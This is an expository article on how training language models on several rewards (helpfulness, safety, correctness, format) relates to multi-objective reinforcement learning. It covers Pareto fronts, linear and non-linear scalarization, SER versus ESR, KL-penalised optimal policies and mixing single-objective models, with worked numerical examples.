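# Training language models on several rewards: how it differs from multi-objective reinforcement learning

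## The two settings and their basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and learns to favour actions that score well. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the score is a list of numbers, one for each goal. A controller for a dam might get one number for the water it supplies to farms and another for the floods it prevents. Planning methods for such problems go back to the 1970s.

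Developers of large language models now face a similar problem. They fine-tune a single model on a reward for helpfulness, another for safety, and often others for correct answers, tidy format or brevity, and they have to decide how much each should count. Papers on this practice borrow much of their vocabulary from MORL. The terms transfer easily, but the theorems behind them rest on assumptions about the decision problem, the source of the rewards and the resources needed to train a policy, several of which fail for language models.

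### Options with more than one score

Classical multi-objective optimisation involves no learning. It starts with a set of options, each with a vector of scores, one per objective, where higher is better. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses a dam as one of its examples. Holding water back through winter and spring leaves more for irrigation in summer but raises the risk of a flood. The possible release plans could be ranked from worst to best on irrigation alone, but the two scores together don't give a single ranking, because one plan may irrigate better than another and also flood more often.

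One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Anyone who wants more of each quality has no reason to pick a dominated option. The options that no other option dominates make up the *Pareto front*. Switching from an option on the front to one that scores higher on some objective always means a lower score on at least one other.

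Reinforcement learning adds time to this picture. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, an agent finds itself in a state and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state, with some probability, and returns a reward. A *policy* is the rule that chooses actions, and in general it gives a probability for each action in each state. The multi-objective version changes one item in this definition: the reward is a vector **r** with one entry per objective. The total over a run is then a vector too, the vector return, and the value of a policy π is its average over runs:

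V(π) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward vector at the first step, r₂ is the reward vector at the second, and the discount factor γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. Dominance and the Pareto front now apply to policies, which are compared by their value vectors.

Nobody can maximise a vector, so at some point a rule has to turn it into one number. This is *scalarization*. When the rule describes how much a user values a given reward vector, Hayes and colleagues call it a *utility function*, written u. The simplest kind is linear. It takes a weight vector w, non-negative numbers that sum to one, and computes

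u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d

for d objectives. Market prices are the natural case. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a mine that yields two minerals, where the worth of a plan is the kilos of each mineral times its price. They also describe how this can go wrong. Suppose one site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has some of both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site, to keep two groups of clients content, and yet there may be no pair of prices at which a weighted sum selects it. That owner has a non-linear utility function. The field usually assumes only that utility is *monotonic*: if every entry of the vector stays the same or rises, utility does not fall.

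Linear scalarization has a practical advantage that explains much of its popularity. Weighting the reward at each step and adding up the results gives the same value as weighting the total, so a designer can apply the weights at every step and use any ordinary single-objective algorithm. Non-linear utilities do not allow this. For example, suppose an agent receives the reward vectors (0, 3) and (3, 0) one after the other, without discounting, and the utility is the lower of the two entries. The return is (3, 3), which has a utility of 3. Applying the same utility at each step gives a total of 0 + 0 = 0, so an agent that maximised this total would be solving a different problem. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with these two vectors and a more elaborate utility function.

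### One policy or a set of policies

A respectable view is that multi-objective methods are unnecessary. Roijers and colleagues quote its most direct statement, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. If this is right, a designer should write down the utility function and use ordinary single-objective reinforcement learning.

They reply that even if a scalar exists, it may not be known when the planning has to be done. A city may want its bus service to balance delay against pollution, and may price the pollution by the cost of tradable permits, but the permit price changes daily and computing a new plan can take longer than a day. Or the decision may belong to a committee that cannot state weights, though its members could easily choose between four finished plans. Even when the utility function is fully known in advance,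 standard algorithms may not apply if it is non-linear, as just described.

When the utility function is unknown during training, the algorithm has to return several policies. A *coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every utility function under consideration. Which policies it needs depends on how much is known about the user. If utility is known to be linear, the set needs a best policy for each possible weight vector, and a few policies may be enough for all of them. If utility could be any monotonic function, the set may need a policy for every point on the Pareto front, unless the user accepts stochastic policies. The user selects a policy from the set later, once the permit price is announced or the committee has met.

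Hayes and colleagues, following Roijers and colleagues, argue for starting from the user's utility when solving a multi-objective problem, because the full Pareto front can take a great deal of computation to find and may contain many policies that no actual user wants. Earlier work tended to treat the whole front as the answer to every such problem. In their view, one policy is enough when the utility function is known and stable, but an agent needs a set of policies when the function is unknown or likely to change, so that it can switch policies instead of relearning from scratch.

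They also object to the common practice of hand-tuning a single reward, in which an engineer guesses the weights, trains, looks at the behaviour, then adjusts the weights and trains again. The engineer can only partly predict what each adjustment will do, and ends up deciding trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as a government in the case of the dam. This criticism predates the boom in chat models, but it applies to a fair amount of the way they are trained.

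### Fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The product of these probabilities over a whole response y to a prompt x is π(y | x), the probability that the model answers x with y. So a language model is a policy, with the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action.

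*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure for this kind of training. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and use examples to teach it to follow instructions. They then set up a source of reward. Next, they repeatedly draw a prompt from a dataset, sample one or more responses from the model, score them, and adjust the model to make responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The difference between a response's score and the expected score is its *advantage*.

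The score can come from a *reward model*, a second network trained on judgments by people or another AI. These annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a network r(x, y) so that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. A helpfulness score of 2 and a safety score of 2 from separately trained reward models are therefore not comparable. Developers can do without a reward model where a program can check the answer. The program might compare the final number with the solution of a maths problem, or run unit tests on generated code, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

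Most recipes also limit how far the model may move. The model as it stood before reinforcement learning serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref, and training maximises

the expected value of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows large when the trained model keeps producing responses that the reference policy gave almost no probability. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty mainly guards against flaws in the reward model, since a policy that drifts far enough from the reference can produce responses that the reward model scores highly but people do not. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on a family of chat models, gives β = 0.01 for the two smaller models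 and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty for long training runs, where programmed checkers are harder to fool.

Three algorithms recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in how they obtain the advantage.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) comes from general reinforcement learning. It trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses that prediction as the expectation. Each update uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that an unconstrained update would be far too large, so the algorithm removes any incentive to move the ratio outside a narrow band, from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. *Llama 2* used ε = 0.2. This band limits a single update, while the KL penalty limits total drift from the reference policy. According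 to Lambert, the band often has no effect with language models, because many runs take only one step per batch of responses and the ratio is still 1 at that step.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) drops the prediction network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the expected reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths question and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Each advantage applies to every token in its answer. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, the model would learn nothing from the prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the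 method, sampled 64 responses per question and used β = 0.04. It kept the KL penalty out of the advantage by making it a separate term in the training loss.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor sampling during training. It works directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, y_c and y_r, and minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

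DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference policy and lowers that of the rejected one. Lambert derives this from the objective with the KL penalty, whose best policy has a known form. DPO assumes that each pair has a winner. With two objectives, one response can easily be more helpful and the other safer, in which case someone has to settle the trade-off before training begins.

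### How several rewards entered the pipeline

Early systems left the trade-off implicit. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, had a single reward model trained on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Annotators weighed accuracy, tone and caution when choosing between responses, but the reward model was trained only on their overall preferences.

In *Llama 2*, Meta trained separate reward models for two of these qualities, helpfulness and safety, reasoning that the tension between them might make it hard for a single model to judge both well. Test accuracy gives this some support, which is stronger for helpfulness than for safety. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model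 62.8%.

Meta recombined its separate safety and helpfulness scores into one reward for PPO, using a switching rule rather than a weighted sum. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe response or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then rescaled the result, which left the order of responses unchanged. This rule is a scalarization, but an odd one by the standards of MORL. On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score has no effect. On an untagged prompt, a safer, equally helpful response can get a lower reward. For example, with a helpfulness score of 0.05, raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 lowers the reward from 0.14 to 0.05, so the rule is not monotonic. Responses that score this low on both may be too rare for this to matter in practice, but most MORL theory assumes monotonic utility, and a rule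 designed for engineering reasons may not satisfy that assumption.

Developers added more rewards when they began using programs to check outputs. The training of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, rewarded correct answers and gave smaller rewards for putting the reasoning between the right markers and for not switching languages partway through. Its last stage combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Other developers penalised length, either to keep training stable or to stop models from reasoning for too long. Lambert lists these additions as common practice. They are very different from a dam operator's objectives, because good formatting doesn't make a wrong answer useful, and a developer may see format as a minor problem to fix early and then ignore.

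Research papers that treat the trade-off as their subject use the older notation almost unchanged. In *Meta-Aligner* (2026), a typical example, K reward models give a response a vector of K scores, a weight vector sets the relative importance of each, and the weighted sum is the reward. One small difference is that Roijers and colleagues apply weights to the value of a policy, which is an average over many runs, whereas these papers apply them to the scores of one response. Both methods give the same result on average for a weighted sum, but they may not for other utility functions.

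### Three responses to one prompt

A small example is enough to show most of these notions at work. One prompt has three possible responses, and two objectives score each of them:

| Response | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For example, if a user asks a risky question, objective 1 could be helpfulness and objective 2 harmlessness. A would then answer in full, B would refuse, and C would give a vague partial answer.

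Response A scores 1 on objective 1 and 0 on objective 2, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.45 on both. No response dominates another, because in every pair each response scores higher on one objective. If the policy must always give the same response, the Pareto front consists of all three, and a user who wants at least some of each quality will choose C.

A language model samples its responses, so it can answer with A half the time and B the other half. Its average score on each objective is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which gives the policy the value (0.5, 0.5) and means it dominates C. Any policy that gives A with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and B otherwise, beats C on both objectives. Once random policies are allowed, the Pareto front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and C lies below it.

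Roijers and colleagues give a similar example in MORL, adapted from D. J. White's 1982 work, with a single state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). An agent that acts repeatedly can alternate between the first two actions without flipping a coin, and if it discounts the future only mildly (γ above 0.5), this dominates always taking the third. A model that answers a prompt once has no second step in which to alternate, so it has to choose between the two at random instead.

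The mix may not be better than C. Its average of (0.5, 0.5) holds only over many conversations, and a person who asks once gets either A, a full answer, or B, a refusal. Roijers and colleagues raise the same worry about medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment by a coin flip may be unacceptable however good the average outcome.

### The two settings side by side

Lambert tabulates the differences between standard reinforcement learning and its use on language models. The comparison below adapts that list to several objectives and adds the size and number of policies. The *Llama 2* models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion.

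| | MORL | Language models with several rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | The environment, as part of the task's definition | Reward models trained on human or AI judgements; programmed checkers |
| Horizon | Many steps, with later rewards usually discounted | Usually one prompt and one response, without discounting; longer for conversations and tool use |
| Starting policy | Usually random | A pretrained model that already follows instructions |
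| Penalty for change | Usually none relative to the starting policy | KL penalty relative to the reference policy; many long runs with checkers omit it |
| Size of policy | Often a lookup table or a small network | Billions of parameters, up to about a trillion |
| Number of policies trained | One for a known utility function, a coverage set for an unknown one | Usually one, for a trade-off that the developer fixes beforehand |

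## The decision problem: one answer to a prompt instead of a long episode

A dam operator decides every day how much water to release, without knowing how much rain will fall. Each day adds to the irrigation and flood scores, and the next day's lake level depends on both the release and the weather. MORL researchers built their theory for problems like this, with many steps, uncertain transitions between states, rewards along the way, and a return that builds up over the whole run, or *episode*. A chat model that answers a single prompt has a much simpler problem. It avoids some of the difficulties that much of the MORL literature deals with, but they come back once the model holds long conversations or uses tools.

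### Two models of text generation

Researchers describe text generation as a decision process in two ways, and *CPGD* (2025) defines both. In the *response-level* model, the whole response is a single action, and the episode then ends. In the *token-level* model, each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action adds one token to it. This transition is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. The reward is usually zero until the text is complete.

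When the reward comes only at the end, the token-level and response-level models describe the same problem. A response has the same probability and the same reward vector in both, so every policy has the same value vector and the Pareto front, the set of best possible trade-offs, doesn't change. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the token-level process therefore reduces to a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and gets a score for it. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use the bandit model from the start. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write out the token-level version but then take the expected score of the complete response, which is equivalent. The choice of model still matters for algorithms that estimate which tokens earned the reward.

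### The utility of an average or the average utility

If a policy can have more than one outcome, someone with a non-linear utility function has to decide whether to average first or to apply the utility function first. MORL has a name for each order. Write G for the vector return of one episode and E for the average over episodes:

- *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) is u(E[G]), the utility of the average return.
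- *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) is E[u(G)], the average utility of the returns.

Applying the utility function before or after averaging the returns makes no difference for a weighted sum, but for other utility functions the order can change which policy is best. According to Hayes and colleagues, MORL researchers mostly apply it after averaging (SER) and have studied applying it before (ESR) far less.

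The three responses from the earlier example show the gap. Response A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.45, 0.45). Suppose utility is the smaller of the two scores, so a response must do reasonably well on both objectives to be useful.

| Policy | Average scores | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A or B, each half the time | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

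Every response from the even mix is either A or B, and both have a utility of zero, so the mix's expected utility under ESR is also zero. The mix is the best choice under SER, but C is the best under ESR.

Under ESR, random choice never helps a model that answers one prompt, because an average of several utilities can't be higher than the best of them. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the best policy is to give the response with the highest utility every time. Training can remove the model's randomness because all of it comes from the model itself. A MORL agent may also face randomness in its environment, which training can't remove. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent with two actions. The first leads, with equal probability, to a state that gives a reward of (3, 0) at every step or to one that gives (0, 3), and the second leads to a state that always gives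 (1, 1). If the agent takes the first action, it can't control which state it ends up in.

The right criterion depends on who gets the outcome and how often. The standard example for ESR is a patient, who goes through a treatment once and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. For SER, *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. One person may need both criteria. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a commuter who wants to stay within a monthly budget and be on time at least 75% of the time with one who can't be late on any day.

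Someone who asks a chat model one question is in the patient's position. A developer looks more like the video company for at least some objectives. If the concern is the computing bill, a short answer to one prompt can offset a long answer to another. But refusing a thousand dangerous requests does not undo the harm from answering one, so a developer who otherwise cares about averages may still want ESR for safety.

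### Why the past matters less

ESR is hard to optimise in MORL because many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a decision into the reward now and the value of everything after it. With this split, an agent can ignore the past, because the reward it already has adds the same amount to every option. The split fails for non-linear utilities because they don't add up step by step.

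In an example from *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026), an agent first receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever it does. It then chooses a second reward, again (4, 0) or (0, 4). Its utility is the smaller entry in the sum of the two rewards. If the agent remembers its first reward, it picks the opposite one and always finishes with (4, 4), which has a utility of 4. If it sees only its current state, it can't tell which reward it got first. Half the time it finishes with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which have a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

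The usual remedy is an *augmented state*, which adds the running total of rewards to the ordinary state. This has a practical drawback that Vamplew and Foale say researchers had overlooked: the agent needs to keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. Engineers may score a clothes-folding robot with thermal cameras and motion capture, and they can normally remove this equipment when training ends. They could train a reward model to replace it, but in the example such a model would learn the average first reward, (2, 2), which doesn't help the agent make its second choice. The best policy can therefore depend on whether the agent can see its rewards. If it could also take a safe route worth (3, 3), it should gamble when it can see its rewards, for a utility of 4, and take the safe route when it can't, because gambling would then average only 2.

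Vamplew and Foale say the agent may not need this memory in environments without chance, or in environments that give non-zero rewards only on the final step. Answering a prompt normally meets both conditions. When the only reward comes at the end, there is no earlier reward to remember. Even if a developer scored the response paragraph by paragraph, the state would determine the scores already received, because it holds every word written so far and a given text has only one possible history. The model would still have to infer those scores from the text, and it might do so badly.

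This removes most of the practical advantage that linear weights have in MORL. Since each response has only one reward vector, a developer can apply any utility function to it, pass the result to PPO or GRPO as an ordinary reward, and train for ESR directly. Meta's switching rule for *Llama 2* worked this way. Lu and Jiang's general definition of scalarization follows the same order. A function turns the scores of one response into a single number, and training maximises the average of that number. OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 also rates individual outputs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes its reward, which penalises an unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for both direct and indirect help. Older refusal training strictly separated requests to answer from requests to refuse, whereas this reward allows safe partial answers, much like C.

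SER, the utility of the average rewards, takes a little more work to optimize. By the chain rule, a small change in it is a weighted sum of the changes in each average, where the weights are the slopes of the utility function at that point. A developer can therefore use ordinary weighted training and update the weights as the averages change. If utility is the smaller of two averages, all the weight goes to the objective with the lower average.

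### What an average over prompts hides

In the A/B/C example, the average is over responses to one prompt. Training also averages over prompts, and Lee and colleagues, like Lu and Jiang, define the value of an objective as its average over a whole dataset. Averaging over prompts can make a sharp conflict between objectives look mild.

Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts. For 90 of them, the model gives an ideal response that scores (1, 1). The other ten are risky questions, and for each one the model has to choose between A, B and C. Utility is again the smaller of the two scores.

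| Responses to the ten risky prompts | Average over all 100 | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to all ten | (1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A to five, B to five | (0.95, 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| C to all ten | (0.945, 0.945) | 0.945 | 0.945 |

On the ten risky prompts, a full score on one objective means zero on the other. Averaged over the dataset, a full score on one lowers the other by only 0.1, so the objectives hardly seem to conflict. The model can produce the second row without choosing at random. If it always answers the same five risky questions in full and always refuses the other five, the dataset average will look well balanced.

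Averaging over prompts can also hide a conflict in the direction of training. Lu and Jiang prove that a small training step changes an objective roughly in proportion to its covariance with the combined score, computed among responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. The covariance is positive when responses with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that objective. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and on the 90 easy prompts the model is still equally likely to give a good response, (1, 1), or a poor one, (0, 0). The covariance for harmlessness on those prompts is then 0.25. On the risky prompts, if A and B are equally likely, it is −0.1, because A has the higher combined score and the lower harmlessness. The average is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.215, so average harmlessness rises over the dataset even though it falls on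 the ten risky prompts, where it matters most.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case of this, which it calls "safety compensation". A common approach to safety training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost, a score for harm, at or below zero. A response with a cost above zero counts as unsafe. If a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second response is unsafe.

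In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that met the limit on average cost even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the same limit did not make it safer. They then replaced the limit with a penalty on the positive part of each response's cost, max(C, 0), so that very safe responses could no longer offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe responses fell. In MORL terms, the limit on the average is an SER criterion and the new penalty is an ESR one.

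### Conversations and agents

When a model acts more than once, much of this simplicity disappears, and the problem becomes much closer to the dam operator's. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning with the training of agents. An agent that searches the web or runs code takes many steps, sees only part of the world's state, and can't be sure what a tool or a user will send back. It may earn rewards for partial progress as well as for finishing, usually with discounting. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a system for training such agents, treats everything the model writes in one call as a single action and adds up the rewards over calls.

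Memory then matters again. Suppose an assistant books a journey in two legs for someone who wants a balance of low cost and comfort. The first leg turns out to be either cheap or comfortable, depending on which seats are left, and the second should make up for whatever the first lacked. This adapts Vamplew and Foale's numerical example. The assistant can solve the problem if the first booking is still in the text it can read, but on a long task it may not be. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) models an agent that can see only a bounded window of its history and can't directly observe its progress. If the first booking has dropped out of that window, the assistant has to choose the second leg without knowing whether the first was cheap or comfortable.

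An agent may not make good use of information even when it can still read it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) compared a standard search agent with one that had an explicit tracker for its tool budget. The standard agent stopped improving as its budget grew, while the agent with the tracker kept improving and achieved a better trade-off between cost and performance. Since an agent could in principle count its own calls, the result suggests that it helps to show the agent the running total, much as an augmented state does. The experiments did not, however, involve a non-linear utility function over several rewards.

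Longer interactions also raise the question of what stretch of time the utility function should cover. Besides ESR and SER, Mertens and colleagues consider a third option, which applies the utility function to the reward at each step and adds up the results. This is the same as ESR when a model gives one response and receives one reward, but the two can differ over a conversation.

Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks each day for a month. The most skilled worker would take in about 17.5 units a day from the most toxic task, well below 25, the midpoint of the model's harm curve for a single day. Over 30 days that adds up to 525, which is above the monthly midpoint of 400. A schedule that looks fine each day can therefore be harmful over the month, so a responsible employer has to watch both. Conversations also involve several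 timescales. One reply with dangerous instructions can do harm at once, while a user may judge help with a long project only at the end, and a developer may track average cost over all users. They argue that MORL has so far not optimised for several timescales at once, so developers of agents can't simply borrow a method for this.

### Whether weighted sums are enough

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using non-linear utility functions because they represent what people want more accurately than a weighted sum, even though they make the algorithms more complicated. For example, if each objective represents a different person's interests, they suggest the generalised Gini function. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight, so it is harder to make up for neglecting one person by pleasing the others.

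Several of the language-model projects they review are linear. One trains on weighted sums of rewards for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, and another fine-tunes a copy of the model for each objective and combines the copies linearly. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the dominant practical workaround for several rewards. Some language-model researchers have tried to move away from it. *UC-MOA* (2025), for example, uses a varied set of increasing, non-linear utility functions. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) notes that most MORL research also focuses on linear utilities, although even a common requirement like a minimum level for each objective is non-linear.

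One reply is that a one-step problem needs fewer of multi-objective reinforcement learning's methods. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) offers some support. Williams trained separate preference models for principles such as toxicity, factuality and sycophancy, and combined their scores with several scalarization functions before running PPO. The choice of function didn't seem to make a significant difference. This may be because most of the responses that a model samples rank the same way on every principle, in which case any increasing function would favour the same ones.

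The method of combining rewards can matter in other settings. Lu and Jiang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, to answer maths problems correctly, concisely and clearly. Linear weighting improved some objectives but worsened others, while eight of the other nine methods improved all three. Some of those methods adjust their weights during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of non-linear utility either.

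The reply is right that a model answering one prompt doesn't need a running total of rewards, and that its developer doesn't have to worry about the Bellman equation. But the number of steps doesn't affect what users want. The A/B/C example has only one step, and a user who judges a response by its smaller score still wants C, which no weighted sum would select. Non-linear utilities are easier to use here than in controlling a dam, because the developer only has to change the formula that combines each response's scores.

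## The reference policy and the penalty for leaving it

When reinforcement learning begins, a language model already gives some responses far more often than others, and the KL penalty lowers the score of any policy that changes those proportions. The best trade-off therefore depends on how the model behaved before reinforcement learning as well as on the rewards. The A/B/C example has so far left this out by treating the three responses as equally easy to obtain.

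### The best policy under the penalty

A developer who combines d rewards with a weight vector w usually maximises

the expected value of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_d r_d(x, y) is the weighted reward. For each prompt, exactly one policy achieves the maximum:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential of its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

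*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β log π*(y | x) − β log π_ref(y | x) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for R in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

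*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes training with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, the reward acts as the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

The formula is easiest to use for comparing two responses. It multiplies the reference policy's odds of one against the other by exp(g/β), where g is the gap between their weighted rewards. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. Without a penalty, as in most MORL, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because only the proportions between the weights matter. For a language model trained with the penalty, the proportions set the trade-off between objectives, and the overall scale affects how far the policy moves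 from the reference.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for real text, because it sums over every possible response. As Liu, Guo and colleagues explain in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), developers instead train a network to approximate π*. The formula describes the end point for a network that can represent any policy, but an actual training run may stop well short of it.

### Combining policies trained on single objectives

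Suppose a developer trains a separate model on each reward, always with the same reference policy and the same β. The best policy for reward i, written π_i, is then proportional to π_ref · exp(r_i / β). Raising each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

π₁^w₁ · … · π_d^w_d ∝ π_ref^(w₁ + … + w_d) · exp(R / β)

If the weights sum to one, the right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward, apart from the factor Z. That policy is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the single-objective policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. Liu and colleagues also cover weights that do not sum to one, in which case the product must include a power of the reference policy.

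The A/B/C example, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), shows this. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B with probability 0.2 each and C with probability 0.6, and β is 0.5.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Best for objective 1 alone | 0.469 | 0.063 | 0.468 |
| Best for objective 2 alone | 0.063 | 0.469 | 0.468 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |

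The last row matches the formula for equal weights. Picking one of the two single-objective models at random for each response would instead give A and B about 27% of the time each and C about 47%. The geometric mean puts more probability on C because both models give C fairly often, while one rarely gives A and the other rarely gives B.

This identity depends on the penalty. Without one, a single-objective policy always gives the response with the highest score, and its probabilities contain no information about the others. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with four responses. One scores 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second, and another scores the reverse. The third scores 0.5 on both, and the fourth scores 0 on both. The third response is the best for equal weights, but neither single-objective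 policy ever gives it. Both policies would stay the same if the third and fourth responses swapped scores, so no method that uses only those policies can determine which response to choose.

Even with a penalty, the models need to share a reference policy and a β. If one model had half the β of the others, its reward would count twice as much in the product, and the result would be best for weights the developer didn't choose.

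The models also have to be exact optima, which trained networks never quite are. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss from using imperfect models is at most 2 · exp(C) · L, where L is the largest error in the log-probability of any response and C is an upper limit on the divergence between the reference policy and the single-objective policies. The bound grows exponentially with C, and one badly wrong probability is enough to make L large. The bound is therefore small only for models that have stayed close to the reference policy and have been trained almost perfectly.

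Another difficulty is that language models write one token at a time. In practice, developers combine the models' probabilities for the next token, rescale them, sample a token and repeat, which differs from taking the geometric mean over whole responses. Suppose two models each begin half their answers with "Generally" and half with "Well". After "Generally", both always continue with the same cautious summary. After "Well", one model gives instructions 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, while the other does the opposite.

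With equal weights, the geometric mean over whole responses is 0.5 for the summary and 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.15 for each of the other two answers. After normalizing, "Well" should open 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5% of answers. Mixing token by token opens 50% of them with "Well", because both models give it a probability of 0.5 as the first word and their probabilities differ only after that.

Shi and colleagues' method, MOD, and PRISM, the method in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, both rely on this approximation. Liu and colleagues tested it in a simpler case by mixing the reference policy with one trained model to imitate a change in β. In a summarisation task, the mixtures performed much like models retrained with the new β, but the gap grew as the mixture extrapolated beyond the trained model.

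### A rare response that is better on both objectives

With a smaller β, the same rewards lead to a very different policy. The table below shows this for equal weights and the same reference policy. It also shows the effect of adding a response D, which scores (0.9, 0.9) but has a reference probability of one in a million. The figures for A, B and C are for the case without D.

| β | A | B | C | D, if added |
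|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.000002 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | almost 1 |

A and B have a weighted reward of 0.5, against 0.45 for C. At β = 0.5, this gap has little effect and the policy stays close to the reference. At β = 0.05, the gap multiplies the odds of A against C by e, about 2.7. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by about 148, and the probability of C falls close to zero.

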